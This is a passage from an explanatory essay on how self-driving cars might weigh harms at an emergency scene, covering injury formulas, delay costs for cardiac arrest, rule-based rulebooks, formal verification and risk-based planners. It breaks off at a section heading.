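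They also stress that nobody can observe both what happened to a person and what would have happened otherwise. A trial shows how each treatment does on average, but usually gives only a range for how many people a treatment harms. The same problem affects the "harm rate" in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which is the share of people who do worse under an action that is better on average. A company could estimate the average effect of its cars' delays from many cases. That may be enough for a planner, but a court would need to know more to decide whether one car's delay caused a particular patient's death.

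### Injury from a collision

Harm from collisions is the easiest to quantify. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) defines risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. It estimates that harm in two steps that are simple enough to compute while driving.

The first step is the change in velocity that the collision would cause. For a road user with mass m₁ and speed v₁, hit by another with mass m₂ and speed v₂ at an angle α, it is:

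Δv₁ = m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) × √(v₁² + v₂² − 2v₁v₂ cos α)

The square root is the speed at which the two approach each other. The fraction in front gives the lighter party the larger share of the change.

The second step converts this into a harm score H between 0 and 1, using a logistic (S-shaped) curve:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c₂))

The score represents the probability of a serious injury, meaning level 3 or higher on a standard six-level scale. The number c₂ depends on where the impact occurs. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients to American crash data, separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists.

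If a 2,000 kg car hits a stationary 80 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s (36 km/h), the pedestrian's velocity changes by 2,000 / 2,080 × 10, or about 9.6 m/s. The car's velocity changes by only 80 / 2,080 × 10, or about 0.4 m/s, so its passenger is in little danger. At half the speed, the pedestrian's change would be 4.8 m/s.

Converting 9.6 m/s to a probability of injury requires the fitted coefficients, which the paper does not include. The formula does show that each additional metre per second multiplies the odds of a serious injury by the same factor, e^c₁. With an invented value of 0.3 for H and a 1% chance of a collision, the pedestrian's risk would be 0.003.

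The model is deliberately simple. It ignores age and sex, as ethics committees have recommended, although an old person is more likely to be seriously injured by the same impact. Geisslinger and colleagues also chose not to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. The formula treats the two parties as masses that move together after the collision, so it leaves out the pedestrian's impact with the road.

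### Harm without a collision

A stationary car is unlikely to hit anyone, so a model like this gives STAY a harm of almost zero. The patient in the ambulance doesn't appear in the calculation at all. Neither do most of the other ways in which a car can hurt people at an emergency scene:

- Delay: an ambulance or fire engine arrives later.
- Obstruction: a crew can't put a ladder or a hose where it needs to go.
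- Damaged equipment: a car drives over a hose, and the water stops.
- Distraction: an officer who is moving a driverless car can't attend to the injured, as happened on Nueces Street.

Geisslinger and colleagues leave out property damage because they think injuries to people should clearly come first. That is sensible for bumpers and fences, but a fire hose protects people, and the model can't account for the harm they could suffer if it is damaged.

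In principle, one can estimate each of these harms as a chain of probabilities. For the hose, these are the chances that the car damages it, that somebody depends on the water at that moment, and that a replacement comes too late. The car can estimate only the first, at best. The evidence on delay is much better, at least for one kind of patient.

### What a minute costs

In cardiac arrest, the heart stops pumping blood. If the cause is a chaotic rhythm called ventricular fibrillation, a shock from a defibrillator can end it, but this works less often as time passes. Stieglis, Verkaik and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination*, studied 3,723 such patients in the Netherlands whose collapse was witnessed. Each additional minute between the emergency call and the first shock was associated with a 6% lower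 relative chance of leaving hospital alive, or about 3 percentage points, since about half of the patients survived.

Other estimates are similar. Johansen, Krumsvik and Slettvoll (2026), in *Timing is survival*, cite a fall of 5% to 12% per minute. They assumed 7% in a simulation of Norwegian ambulance services, and found that calling one minute earlier in Bergen would raise survival from 47.7% to 51.2%. *Longer collapse-to-first-medical-contact interval is independently associated with ROSC in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* cites registry studies from Japan, Korea and Sweden, which found that each additional minute of ambulance response time reduced the odds of surviving without brain damage by 10% to 15%. That would lower an even chance by about three or four percentage points.

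These associations can mislead. In the data the last paper analysed, patients who waited *longer* for medical help were more likely to regain a heartbeat, perhaps only because they differed from the other patients. The harm from each minute of delay also varies. According to the review *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, irreversible brain injury speeds up after about four minutes without circulation if nobody starts chest compressions.

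Suppose the patient in the street scene has a 2% chance of being in cardiac arrest, and that each minute of delay would then reduce the chance of survival by 8 percentage points. Both figures are invented for illustration. One minute of delay adds 0.02 × 0.08 = 0.0016 expected deaths, or one death for every 625 such delays.

Eight points is more than twice the estimate from the Dutch data. Using three points gives 0.0006 expected deaths per delay, or about one death in 1,700 delays. Even this may be too high for cardiac arrest, since a late ambulance does not always mean a late shock. In the Dutch study, 62% of patients got their first shock from an automated defibrillator, which police officers, firefighters and passers-by can use. But the calculation leaves out strokes, severe bleeding and every other condition that gets worse with time.

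A rough estimate like this is still useful because it puts delay on the same scale as collisions. A 1% chance of hitting a pedestrian who would then have a 16% chance of dying also amounts to 0.0016 expected deaths, so a planner could weigh the delay against that risk. The estimate can also help determine how long the car should spend deciding. Ten seconds spent checking whether the officer is waving at this car or another one would add less than 0.0003 expected deaths, while standing still for five minutes would add 0.008, thirty times as much.

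*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) argues that simply adding up such numbers over everyone affected can mislead. A policy that is certain to harm one particular person has the same expected harm as one that gives each of a thousand people a one in a thousand chance of that harm, yet most people see them differently. It also matters whether the victims all come from one disadvantaged group. And people sometimes overweight small probabilities and sometimes treat them as zero. A fleet that caused 625 such delays a year would cause about one death a year, even though 0.0016 is easy to treat as zero in a single encounter.

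### Rewarding a machine for what happens to others

So far, someone has to list every kind of harm in advance. Research on side effects tries to avoid this in reinforcement learning, where software (an "agent") learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. If the reward covers only the task, the agent doesn't learn to avoid damaging anything else. Some researchers penalise an agent for reducing its own ability to do other things later. This can stop a robot from breaking a vase, but it does little to stop a self-driving car from blocking an ambulance, because the car can still do everything it could do before.

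Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, score the effect on others instead. When the agent finishes its task, it gets an extra reward based on how well others can expect to do afterward. The agent may not know who the others are or what they want, so it averages over a range of possibilities. Two "caring coefficients" set the weights, α₁ for the agent's own reward and α₂ for everyone else's.

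They tested the idea in simple grid worlds. In one experiment, two agents each had to build a box in a factory that they could enter only with a key, and there was only one key. Both agents acted at the same time, so here the first agent received a share of the second agent's reward as they went along. With α₁ set to 1, the results were as follows (each step costs a point, so numbers closer to zero are better):

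| Weight on the other agent (α₂) | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between about 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses one point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so even a weight just over 1/90 is enough to change the first agent's behaviour. Blocking an ambulance may often be similar, because moving a few metres barely affects the passenger and could help the patient a lot. If so, the exact weight matters much less than whether it is above zero.

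Too much weight on one party can hurt another. In a second example, the agent's shortest route crosses someone's garden. With a weight of 1 on the owner, the agent walks around the garden. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, and a third agent then has to take the long way too. In a shorter restatement, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) suggest giving more weight to whoever is worse off. This is one way to set the weights, but someone still has to choose it.

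The method also needs a default to compare outcomes against. One version penalises the agent only if others end up worse off than they were at the start, and does not reward it for making them better off. If the ambulance is already stuck behind the car at the start, the blockage is part of the default, so the car gets no reward for clearing the way. The basic version rewards helping, so it would suit this case better.

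Alamdari and colleagues list several limits of their approach. Their main method assumes that others act only after the agent has finished, which is roughly true of a household robot that works while the family is out, but not of a car in traffic. Their version for simultaneous action drops this assumption, but it assumes that the others follow fixed routines, whereas firefighters change their plans when a car gets in the way. Under the main method, an agent may also put off finishing to avoid the penalty. Different people's rewards may not be on the same scale. Above all, the method needs realistic estimates of what others want and how well they can expect to do, and the paper does not try to provide them. For the patient in the street scene, the estimate would have to come from something like the survival figures above.

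A newer approach measures harm without needing to know what people want. It tracks a bystander's empowerment, meaning how much their actions still affect what happens next. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to increase one user's empowerment in grid worlds full of movable boxes. Depending on the conditions, a bystander had less empowerment than with a randomly acting assistant in 27% to 96% of the worlds. The assistants had no goal of getting in the bystander's way, and more capable assistants were not always worse for the bystander.

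Measuring harm as a loss of options comes closer to capturing obstruction than any injury formula does. A fire crew loses options when a car stands where the ladder should go, even if nobody can yet say who will suffer for it. But exact empowerment is too hard to compute in a setting as complex as a street, so a car would have to approximate it. Losing options is also not always a harm, since the tape around a fire scene takes options away from bystanders and keeps them safe.

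## Can the right conduct be written as rules?

Even with a perfect measure of harm, a car could not determine whether an officer's wave overrides a red light or whether it may ever drive over a fire hose. The designers of a rule-based system have to settle such questions in advance and word the rules so that a machine applying them literally does what the designers meant.

### Asimov's laws, taken literally

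In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2014), Goodall replaced "robot" with "automated vehicle" in Asimov's three laws. Sudden braking can give passengers whiplash, so a car that followed the First Law literally would not brake hard, even to avoid a collision. But if somebody got hurt because it didn't brake, it would violate the same law, which also forbids letting a person come to harm. It might also stay in the driveway, because entering traffic always carries some risk of injury.

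A human reader assumes that the law means serious harm, or harm that nothing outweighs. A designer could add rules to spell that out, but Goodall thought this "somewhat futile", because cars keep encountering freak accidents and new road designs. Someone would also have to decide what is right in every situation. If a bus swerves into the car's lane on a bridge, should the car's response depend on how many passengers the bus carries, or on whether they are children? He concluded that rules can guide a car in many situations but can't make up a complete ethical system. Some philosophers go further and deny that anyone could codify morality.

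Rules against harm are hard to write partly because a car can't easily detect harm. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, replaced "harm" with "collision". Under their rules, a car must not hit a pedestrian or cyclist. It must not hit another vehicle, unless avoiding the vehicle means hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. It must not hit any other object, unless avoiding the object means breaking either of the first two rules. The car only has to classify what is around it, not predict injuries. Gerdes and Thornton admitted that such a car might cause great property damage to spare a pedestrian a minor injury, but thought the public might accept that in return for clarity.

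Like the injury formula, though, these rules leave out harm without a collision, so STAY satisfies all three however long the ambulance waits.

### Constraints and costs

Once designers have a list of rules, they have to decide how strictly each one binds. One option is to make it a term in the car's cost function. In Gerdes and Thornton's basic example, the cost of a path is:

J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

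Here e is the car's distance from the path it should follow, δ is its steering angle, and the sums run over a series of moments in the near future. The weights C₁ and C₂ set the trade-off. A larger C₂ gives a smoother ride, but the car follows the path less closely.

Gerdes and Thornton use a hard constraint that excludes every path that hits a pedestrian, as long as another path exists. One could instead add a cost term for hitting a pedestrian and make its weight a million times larger than the others. But weights of such different sizes can make the calculation unstable and produce extreme or rapidly changing commands. They also obscure the fact that no amount of smooth steering is worth a pedestrian's life. Gerdes and Thornton compare costs to consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes, and constraints to deontology, which judges acts by rules and duties.

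Hard constraints can leave a car with no way forward. In one simulation, an obstacle blocks the car's lane. If the software treats both lane boundaries as hard constraints, the car stops behind the obstacle and stays there. Together they form a larger obstacle for the next vehicle, which at an emergency scene could be an ambulance. The usual remedy is a soft constraint, which the software must satisfy unless no option satisfies every constraint. In that case, the software can violate the soft constraint, but doing so carries a very high penalty. Designers can rank soft constraints by giving some higher penalties than others.

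Gerdes and Thornton suggest treating collision avoidance as a constraint and most traffic law as a cost, since human drivers already cross a double yellow line to get round a parked vehicle. A car designed this way could run a red light to let an ambulance through. With badly chosen weights, it could also run one because its passenger was late. Any cost can be outweighed by a large enough cost elsewhere, so designers who want to rule out such trades need a strict ranking of goals.

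### Ranking the rules

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) described rulebooks, the method they used on driverless cars at nuTonomy, where they worked. Each rule is a function that scores every possible outcome, with zero for full compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. For a speed limit, the score might be the time spent above it, so that a car that has to speed does so as briefly as possible. For injury, it might be the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. No outcome is off limits, because a car may have only bad options and must still choose one.

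The rules have priorities. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-priority rule that x violates less. When the rules form a single list, this works like alphabetical order. The top rule decides which outcome is better, and each later rule matters only if the outcomes tie on all the rules above it. Planners still use such an order, as in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026).

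A rulebook doesn't have to rank every pair of rules. If two rules aren't ranked against each other, some outcomes can't be compared, and the carmaker may choose either. Censi and colleagues give the example of a car passing a stationary vehicle, where keeping a safe distance conflicts with staying in the lane. The planner squeezed past within the lane when they ranked lane keeping higher, and crossed the lane boundary when they ranked distance higher.

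### The street scene as a rulebook

Suppose the car has four rules, in this order: avoid injury, obey an officer, obey traffic signals, protect emergency equipment. Give each option a 1 if it breaks a rule and a 0 if it doesn't. If the software recognises that the officer is waving this car through the light, the scores are:

| Option | Injury | Officer | Signal | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
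| STAY | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GO | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| SIDE | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The injury rule eliminates SIDE, which endangers the firefighters. The officer rule then eliminates STAY, so the car chooses GO without applying the signal rule.

If the software doesn't recognise the officer, every option scores 0 on the officer rule. The signal rule then eliminates GO, and the car stays. The car also stays if it recognises the officer but its designers have ranked signals above officers. If the designers leave officers and signals unranked, STAY and GO are not comparable, and whoever programs the details decides the main moral question in the scene.

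GO scores 0 in the injury column only because the designers have set a level of risk below which the injury rule counts as satisfied. Driving through a red light always carries some risk, even with an officer present. If the injury rule scored the exact risk of a collision, STAY would nearly always come out slightly ahead, and the officer rule would almost never affect the choice. Goodall's car in the driveway has the same problem. By setting the threshold, the designers decide how much danger to accept in order to obey an officer, which is the kind of trade-off a strict ranking was supposed to rule out.

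None of the four rules mentions the ambulance. Suppose a designer adds "make way for emergency vehicles" between the rules on signals and equipment. If the car fails to recognise the officer and can't see the firefighters, GO breaks the signal rule, STAY breaks the new rule, and SIDE breaks only the equipment rule, which ranks last, so the car drives over the hose. Swapping the last two rules saves the hose but leaves the ambulance stuck. Each rule is sensible, and so is its place in the order, but their combined effect is easy to miss until someone works through the case.

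Censi and colleagues proved that adding a rule at the very bottom of a rulebook preserves every strict preference the rulebook already had, and they warn that adding one anywhere else may not. But a rule at the bottom only breaks ties, and a rule about ambulances presumably belongs higher up. Their production software had about 15 rules. They estimated that they would need about 200 to cover the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore completely, including not scaring farm animals. With 200 rules, 19,900 pairs could conflict, although the team planned to sort the rules into about a dozen priority groups.

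### What a proof covers

No designer can work through that many conflicts by hand, but a computer can search for some of them. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, built a program called Ethan to control an unmanned aircraft. It normally follows plans that its designers have already checked against the rules of the air. If no such plan applies, or if those it has tried don't work, it does the following:

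1. It asks a separate planner for new plans.
2. The planner marks each plan with the ethical concerns it might violate, such as "do not collide with people".
3. Ethan compares the most serious concern that each plan violates. If these are equally serious, it prefers the plan with fewer violations at that rank, and then looks at lower ranks.
4. It carries out the best plan, and if that fails, it tries the next best.

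In one scenario, the brakes fail as the aircraft lines up on a runway, and Ethan turns left. This could damage the aircraft and the runway lights. A right turn could damage the aircraft and hit a member of staff, and going straight ahead could hit a manned aircraft, which the policy ranks as the worst outcome.

In another scenario, a second aircraft approaches head on and doesn't give way. Dennis and colleagues checked this scenario with a model checker, a program that explores every possible run of a model. The intruder could appear or vanish at any point, and each plan could succeed or fail. The checks showed that whenever Ethan chose a plan that violated a concern, every untried plan violated one at least as serious. The model was tiny. Each property involved 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds to check, and Dennis and colleagues left open how well the method scales.

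A probable misprint in the paper shows why such checks are useful. The printed program for the brake failure numbers the four concerns in the opposite order to the text. Under the paper's definition, an aircraft with those numbers would carry straight on towards the manned aircraft, but the text reports that Ethan turned left. A model checker could catch an error like this if someone stated the intended order separately, as Dennis and colleagues did for the intruder scenario.

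The proof makes several assumptions. The planner must offer a good option and label each plan correctly, and these tests used hand-written stand-ins for the planner. Each plan either violates a concern or doesn't. The designers must know every context in advance, and the aircraft can be in only one at a time, whereas a car can be in ordinary traffic and at an emergency scene at once. Finally, the program's beliefs about its surroundings must be correct. The later version, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), includes this condition in its main result, which is that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

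Ethan also begins ethical reasoning only when its normal plans run out or fail. In the street scene, waiting at a red light is a normal plan, and the car detects no sign that the plan is failing. A car designed like Ethan might therefore never compare its options.

*Formal Raising* (2026) cites Ethan and newer work that uses model checking on a drone whose possible actions are obligatory, permissible or forbidden. The paper proposes applying ethical verification throughout an AI system's development.

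### The house that would not evacuate

A program can follow its rules perfectly even when the rules are wrong. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, report that they once used Asimov's laws as a test code of ethics for a robot that steers people away from danger. Model checking confirmed that the robot broke the Third Law only when every alternative broke the First or Second. A car that refused to leave the driveway would also pass this check, because the check only tests whether the program follows the laws.

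They also describe a mistake they made when they programmed a smart home with the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology. Roughly, it permits an act with a bad side effect but forbids using something bad as the means to something good. In their model, having the lights on had a value of −1, because it uses electricity, and people being safe had a value of +10. When a fire broke out in the dark, people needed the lights to see their way out. The house did not evacuate anyone, because the lights counted as a bad means to a good end.

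The rules were short and looked reasonable, and Dennis and Fisher argue that many people would have approved them without noticing the problem. A car could go wrong in the same way. If its designers gave a negative value to crossing a red light, and crossing was the means of letting the ambulance through, the principle would forbid GO whatever the officer did.

Dennis and Fisher conclude that designers need to verify that the program follows its rules, and also to test whether those rules produce the right answer in situations where people agree on what it is. One such test for the smart home was whether it always evacuates in a fire, by day or by night. A test for a car might be whether it always goes when an officer waves it through and the way is clear. These tests can reveal a bad rule, but only in situations that someone thought to include.

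### Blame and safe distances

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) covers less and proves more about it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, which makes driving technology. They start from the legal duty to take reasonable care and give it a mathematical form based on five rules:

- Do not hit someone from behind.
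- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- If you can avoid an accident without causing another, you must.

The term "reasonable care" is vague, and for the rule about hitting someone from behind they replace it with a distance. Suppose a car at speed v₁ follows another at speed v₂. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes at its maximum rate B. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, during which it may still be accelerating at up to a, and then it brakes at a rate of at least b. To avoid a collision, it needs a gap of at least:

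d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B

(or zero if the result is negative). Suppose both cars drive at 14 m/s, about 50 km/h. With invented values of ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the safe distance is about 23 metres.

When the gap becomes smaller than this, the situation is dangerous and the rear car must respond properly. That means accelerating by no more than a during the response time and then braking by at least b until the gap is safe again. If the rear car is standing still, it must not start. A collision can only happen after a dangerous situation has begun, so a car that always responds properly never hits the car in front. If there is a collision, whoever failed to respond properly is to blame. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proved that no collisions occur along the direction of travel, using a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a mathematical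 proof.

The guarantee depends on the chosen values. If the front car brakes harder than B, the proof no longer applies. An extremely high B would cover every case, but the rear car would then have to assume the car ahead could stop instantly, and the safe distance in the example would grow to about 35 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set these values, balancing safety against traffic flow.

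Avoiding blame can also conflict with reducing harm. Censi and colleagues simulated a car driving at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When the rulebook prioritized avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, the car stayed in its lane, where the impact would be harder.

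RSS also covers only collisions, so a car is never at fault under RSS for choosing STAY. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) restates RSS in a logic of obligations and permissions, so one can derive what the rules imply, but the paper does not cover general traffic law.

### Turning traffic law into logic

Traffic law already covers ambulances and officers, so one could translate it into formal rules instead of inventing new ones. Researchers have translated rules for motorways and intersections into temporal logic, which can express that a condition must hold always, eventually or until something else happens. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) surveys such methods, including work on exceptions to traffic rules.

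*NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes a system that does the translation automatically, and one of its examples is Virginia's law on emergency vehicles. When such a vehicle approaches with lights and siren on, other drivers must move to the nearest edge of the road, clear of any intersection, and stop until it has passed, unless a police officer directs them otherwise. In words, the resulting formula is:

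*Always: if an emergency vehicle is approaching with lights and siren, and no officer is directing traffic, then eventually the car is stopped outside any junction, on the shoulder or in the rightmost lane, and stays there until the vehicle is no longer approaching or an officer directs traffic.*

This formula is close to the law and includes the exception for officers. But "eventually" has no deadline, so a car could ignore the ambulance, park in the right-hand lane at the end of its trip, and still satisfy the formula, since by then no ambulance would be approaching. A deadline in seconds would fix this, but someone would have to choose it, because the law as summarised doesn't give one.

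The exception also loses most of its content, because the formula's only input about the officer is whether one is directing traffic, not what the officer is signalling or to whom. When an officer is present, the duty to pull over disappears and nothing replaces it, so the formula permits STAY, GO and SIDE in the street scene. A separate rule would have to require the car to follow the officer's signal. According to *NeuroSTAR*, the system captured the necessary timing and order of events in 83.9% of the sections of Virginia law tested. It often lost distinctions because the software had no input that could express them.

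### The case for writing priorities down

Defenders of written rules can accept most of this. They claim that people can find and correct a fault in a written priority before it hurts anyone, as with the missing deadline in the Virginia formula. Gerdes and Thornton argue that once a car's priorities are written as costs and constraints, programmers, regulators and other road users can discuss them openly. Censi and colleagues add that national or global regulations, not engineers, should set the most important priorities after public debate and leave carmakers only the details.

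Explanations matter after a failure too. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, observe that people tolerate a satnav that picks strange routes without explanation, but are less likely to accept a machine that violates their privacy and can't explain why. At an emergency scene, an explanation would also help with repairs. If a car with a rulebook ignored an officer, its log would show whether it had failed to recognise the officer or had ranked the signal higher. The public accounts of Guadalupe don't establish which happened there.

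This seems a good answer for conflicts that designers can foresee. Officers have long directed cars through red lights, so a company has little excuse for not writing a rule that puts the officer's signal above the light. Goodall's point that no list of rules is complete is not a reason to leave out the ones we know. A company could also place a few such rules over a learned system instead of building the whole planner from them.

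The defence is weaker on perception, because every rule needs a source of facts. In their 2018 survey, Dennis and Fisher found that tests of ethical reasoning systems mostly gave the software its facts in a suitable form or used very simple methods to obtain them. They cite a program for autonomous weapons whose developers called accurate identification of targets "a major assumption". The rule about officers similarly assumes that the car can identify an officer and tell who the signal is for. A camera and a neural network might give an 80% probability that the person ahead is an officer and is waving at this car, but the rule needs a yes or a no. With a cutoff of 90%, the car would stay where it was, whether the ambulance behind it was empty or carried someone in cardiac arrest.

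## Can a car compare risks to different people while it drives?

A planner that works with probabilities doesn't need such a cutoff. If there is an 80% chance that the officer is waving at this car, the planner can estimate the danger of driving off in each case and weight the two estimates by 80% and 20%. It can do the same for every option and every person nearby. The moral question is then how much risk the car may place on each person.

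### From dilemmas to risk

Philosophers call this approach the ethics of risk. In these terms, the trolley problem is a special case in which every probability is 0 or 1. According to Geisslinger and colleagues, an expert group advising the European Commission also treats dilemmas as a limiting case of risk management, and Germany's ethics code for automated driving refers to "balancing risks".

Geisslinger's 2024 dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, gives an everyday example. A car drives between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. Most likely nobody gets hurt, wherever the car is in its lane. But moving right raises the cyclist's risk and moving left raises the passenger's, so over many such encounters the car's usual position affects who gets hurt. Carmakers have a reason to favour the passenger, because people tend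 to agree that cars should minimise overall risk but prefer a car that puts their own safety first.

A car that accepted no risk at all would behave like Goodall's car in the driveway, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

### Sample, sort, score, repeat

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp built a planner on this basis at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). It looks two seconds ahead and makes a new plan every tenth of a second, in four steps:

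1. It samples many trajectories that start from the car's current position and speed, and estimates the risk each one creates for each road user.
2. It sorts them into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision, too risky, and valid.
3. It scores the trajectories in the best level that isn't empty.
4. It starts to carry out the one with the lowest cost, then begins again.

A neural network predicts the most likely path of each road user, with a bell-shaped distribution around it to represent the uncertainty. The planner uses this prediction to calculate the probability of a collision at each moment, then multiplies it by the harm estimated with the injury formula. A person's risk under a trajectory is the highest of these values over the two seconds, rather than their sum, because the chances of hitting the same person at successive moments are not independent.

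The car gives each valid trajectory a score that combines risk, comfort and progress towards the destination. If no trajectory is valid, the score includes only risk.

### Four ways to compare risks

The risk part of the cost combines four principles:

J = w₁J_overall + w₂J_equality + w₃J_worst − w₁J_resp

Here R is a person's risk, H is the harm they would suffer in a collision, and n is the number of people.

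- **Overall risk:** J_overall = (R₁ + … + Rₙ) / n. This is the average risk.
- **Equality:** J_equality is the difference in risk between two people, averaged over all pairs.
- **Worst-off:** J_worst = (largest H)^γ. This looks at the worst possible injury, however unlikely. The exponent γ is at least 1 and shrinks the number, which would otherwise swamp the other terms.
- **Responsibility:** J_resp = r₁R₁ + … + rₙRₙ. Each r is between 0 and 1 and discounts the risk of someone who is responsible for the danger.

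One online version of the article repeats the overall-risk term at the end of the formula, where the responsibility term should be. The repeated term would cancel the first and leave overall risk out of the formula. The July 2022 preprint by Geisslinger and colleagues ends the formula with the responsibility term, which fits their explanation.

There seems to be another slip in the formula, because the overall term is divided by the number of people but the responsibility term isn't. With five people at the scene, each person's risk has a weight of 0.2 in the overall term. If one of them had an r of 0.5, subtracting the responsibility term would leave a weight of −0.3, and raising that person's risk would improve a path's score. Geisslinger and colleagues say their formula prevents this, but it does so only if both terms are divided by the number of people.

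Why use several principles? In his dissertation, Geisslinger gives a case against relying on each of the first three alone:

| Principle used alone | Option it chooses | Option it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Overall risk | 50% chance of harm 1.0 to one person, no risk to the other | 50% chance of harm 0.6 to each |
| Equality | Certain harm of 1.0 to both | 10% chance of harm 0.1 to one person, no risk to the other |
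| Worst-off | Certain harm of 0.6 to one and 0.5 to the other | 50% chance of harm 1.0 to each |

The equality principle's choice is absurd. The other two are debatable.

Responsibility depends partly on traffic law. The planner calculates the area that each road user can reach physically and legally. If a collision would happen outside that area, the road user counts as responsible for it. Drivers of motor vehicles also always get a small responsibility value, r, because their vehicles create most of the danger in traffic. One purpose of assigning responsibility is to discourage pedestrians from stepping out in front of a car because they know it will stop. But the software can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is fleeing danger. A firefighter working in a traffic lane might also be outside the area where pedestrians may legally walk, and the car would then give less weight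 to the firefighter's safety unless someone had programmed an exception.

These formulas can also be used to train a driving policy. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses the overall and equality terms as costs during training.

### Maximum acceptable risk

The second step requires a limit above which a trajectory counts as too risky, which Geisslinger and colleagues call the maximum acceptable risk. The car may choose a trajectory above this limit only if every alternative is also above it. Society already sets such limits indirectly, for example through speed limits.

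In one simulation, a car came up behind a slow scooter on a rural road with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a limit on risk, the car overtook, because the planner penalized driving far below the target speed more heavily than the risk. With a limit of 10⁻⁷, the car stayed behind, although nobody had written a rule about overtaking. This works only if the planner plans far enough ahead. With a horizon of one second instead of two, the planner could not properly assess the danger of overtaking.

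Choosing the limit is difficult. *Maximum acceptable risk as criterion for decision making* (2023) makes a first attempt by comparing automated cars with other kinds of transport.

### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared three planners in 2,000 simulated scenarios from the United States, Europe and China. Some scenarios were recordings of real traffic and others were designed to be dangerous. The ethical planner used the principles above, the selfish one minimised only the car's own risk, and the standard one ignored risk.

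The comparison covered the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. With the ethical planner, the car faced about as much risk as with the selfish planner, but third parties faced much less, especially vulnerable road users such as pedestrians and cyclists. Risks were highest for every group with the standard planner.

The dissertation repeats the test and adds up the harm from the simulated accidents, with each injury scored between 0 and 1. It also tests each principle on its own.

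| Planner | Own car | Third parties | Vulnerable road users (included in third parties) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Ethical | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Overall risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

Most of the benefit came from considering risk at all, since even the selfish planner caused only slightly more than half the harm of the standard one. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical one more than halved the harm to vulnerable road users but raised the harm to its own car by about 6%. Harm to people in other vehicles, calculated by subtracting the harm to vulnerable road users from the harm to all third parties, also rose from 3.16 to 4.23.

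The combination hardly improved on the simplest principle, minimising overall risk. That principle alone caused slightly less total harm than the combination and nearly as little harm to vulnerable road users. The worst-off principle is meant to protect whoever would suffer most, but on its own it harmed vulnerable road users more than the selfish planner did.

Adding a maximum acceptable risk of 10⁻⁵ to the ethical planner reduced total harm from 15.21 to 12.00. A stricter limit of 10⁻⁶ reduced it only to 12.73, probably because the other vehicles followed fixed paths and would drive into a car that slowed down or stopped.

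The main weakness of the test is that the simulated traffic did not react to the automated car, as real drivers would. This also meant that Geisslinger and colleagues could not test the responsibility principle, because avoiding a collision was always up to the automated car. Little evidence supports the weights, either. The article assumed equal weights, and the dissertation took them from an online survey of 247 people, mostly German and male. TUM (2023) said that it had validated the software only in simulation and planned to try it on the street in its research vehicle, EDGAR.

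### Is it fast enough?

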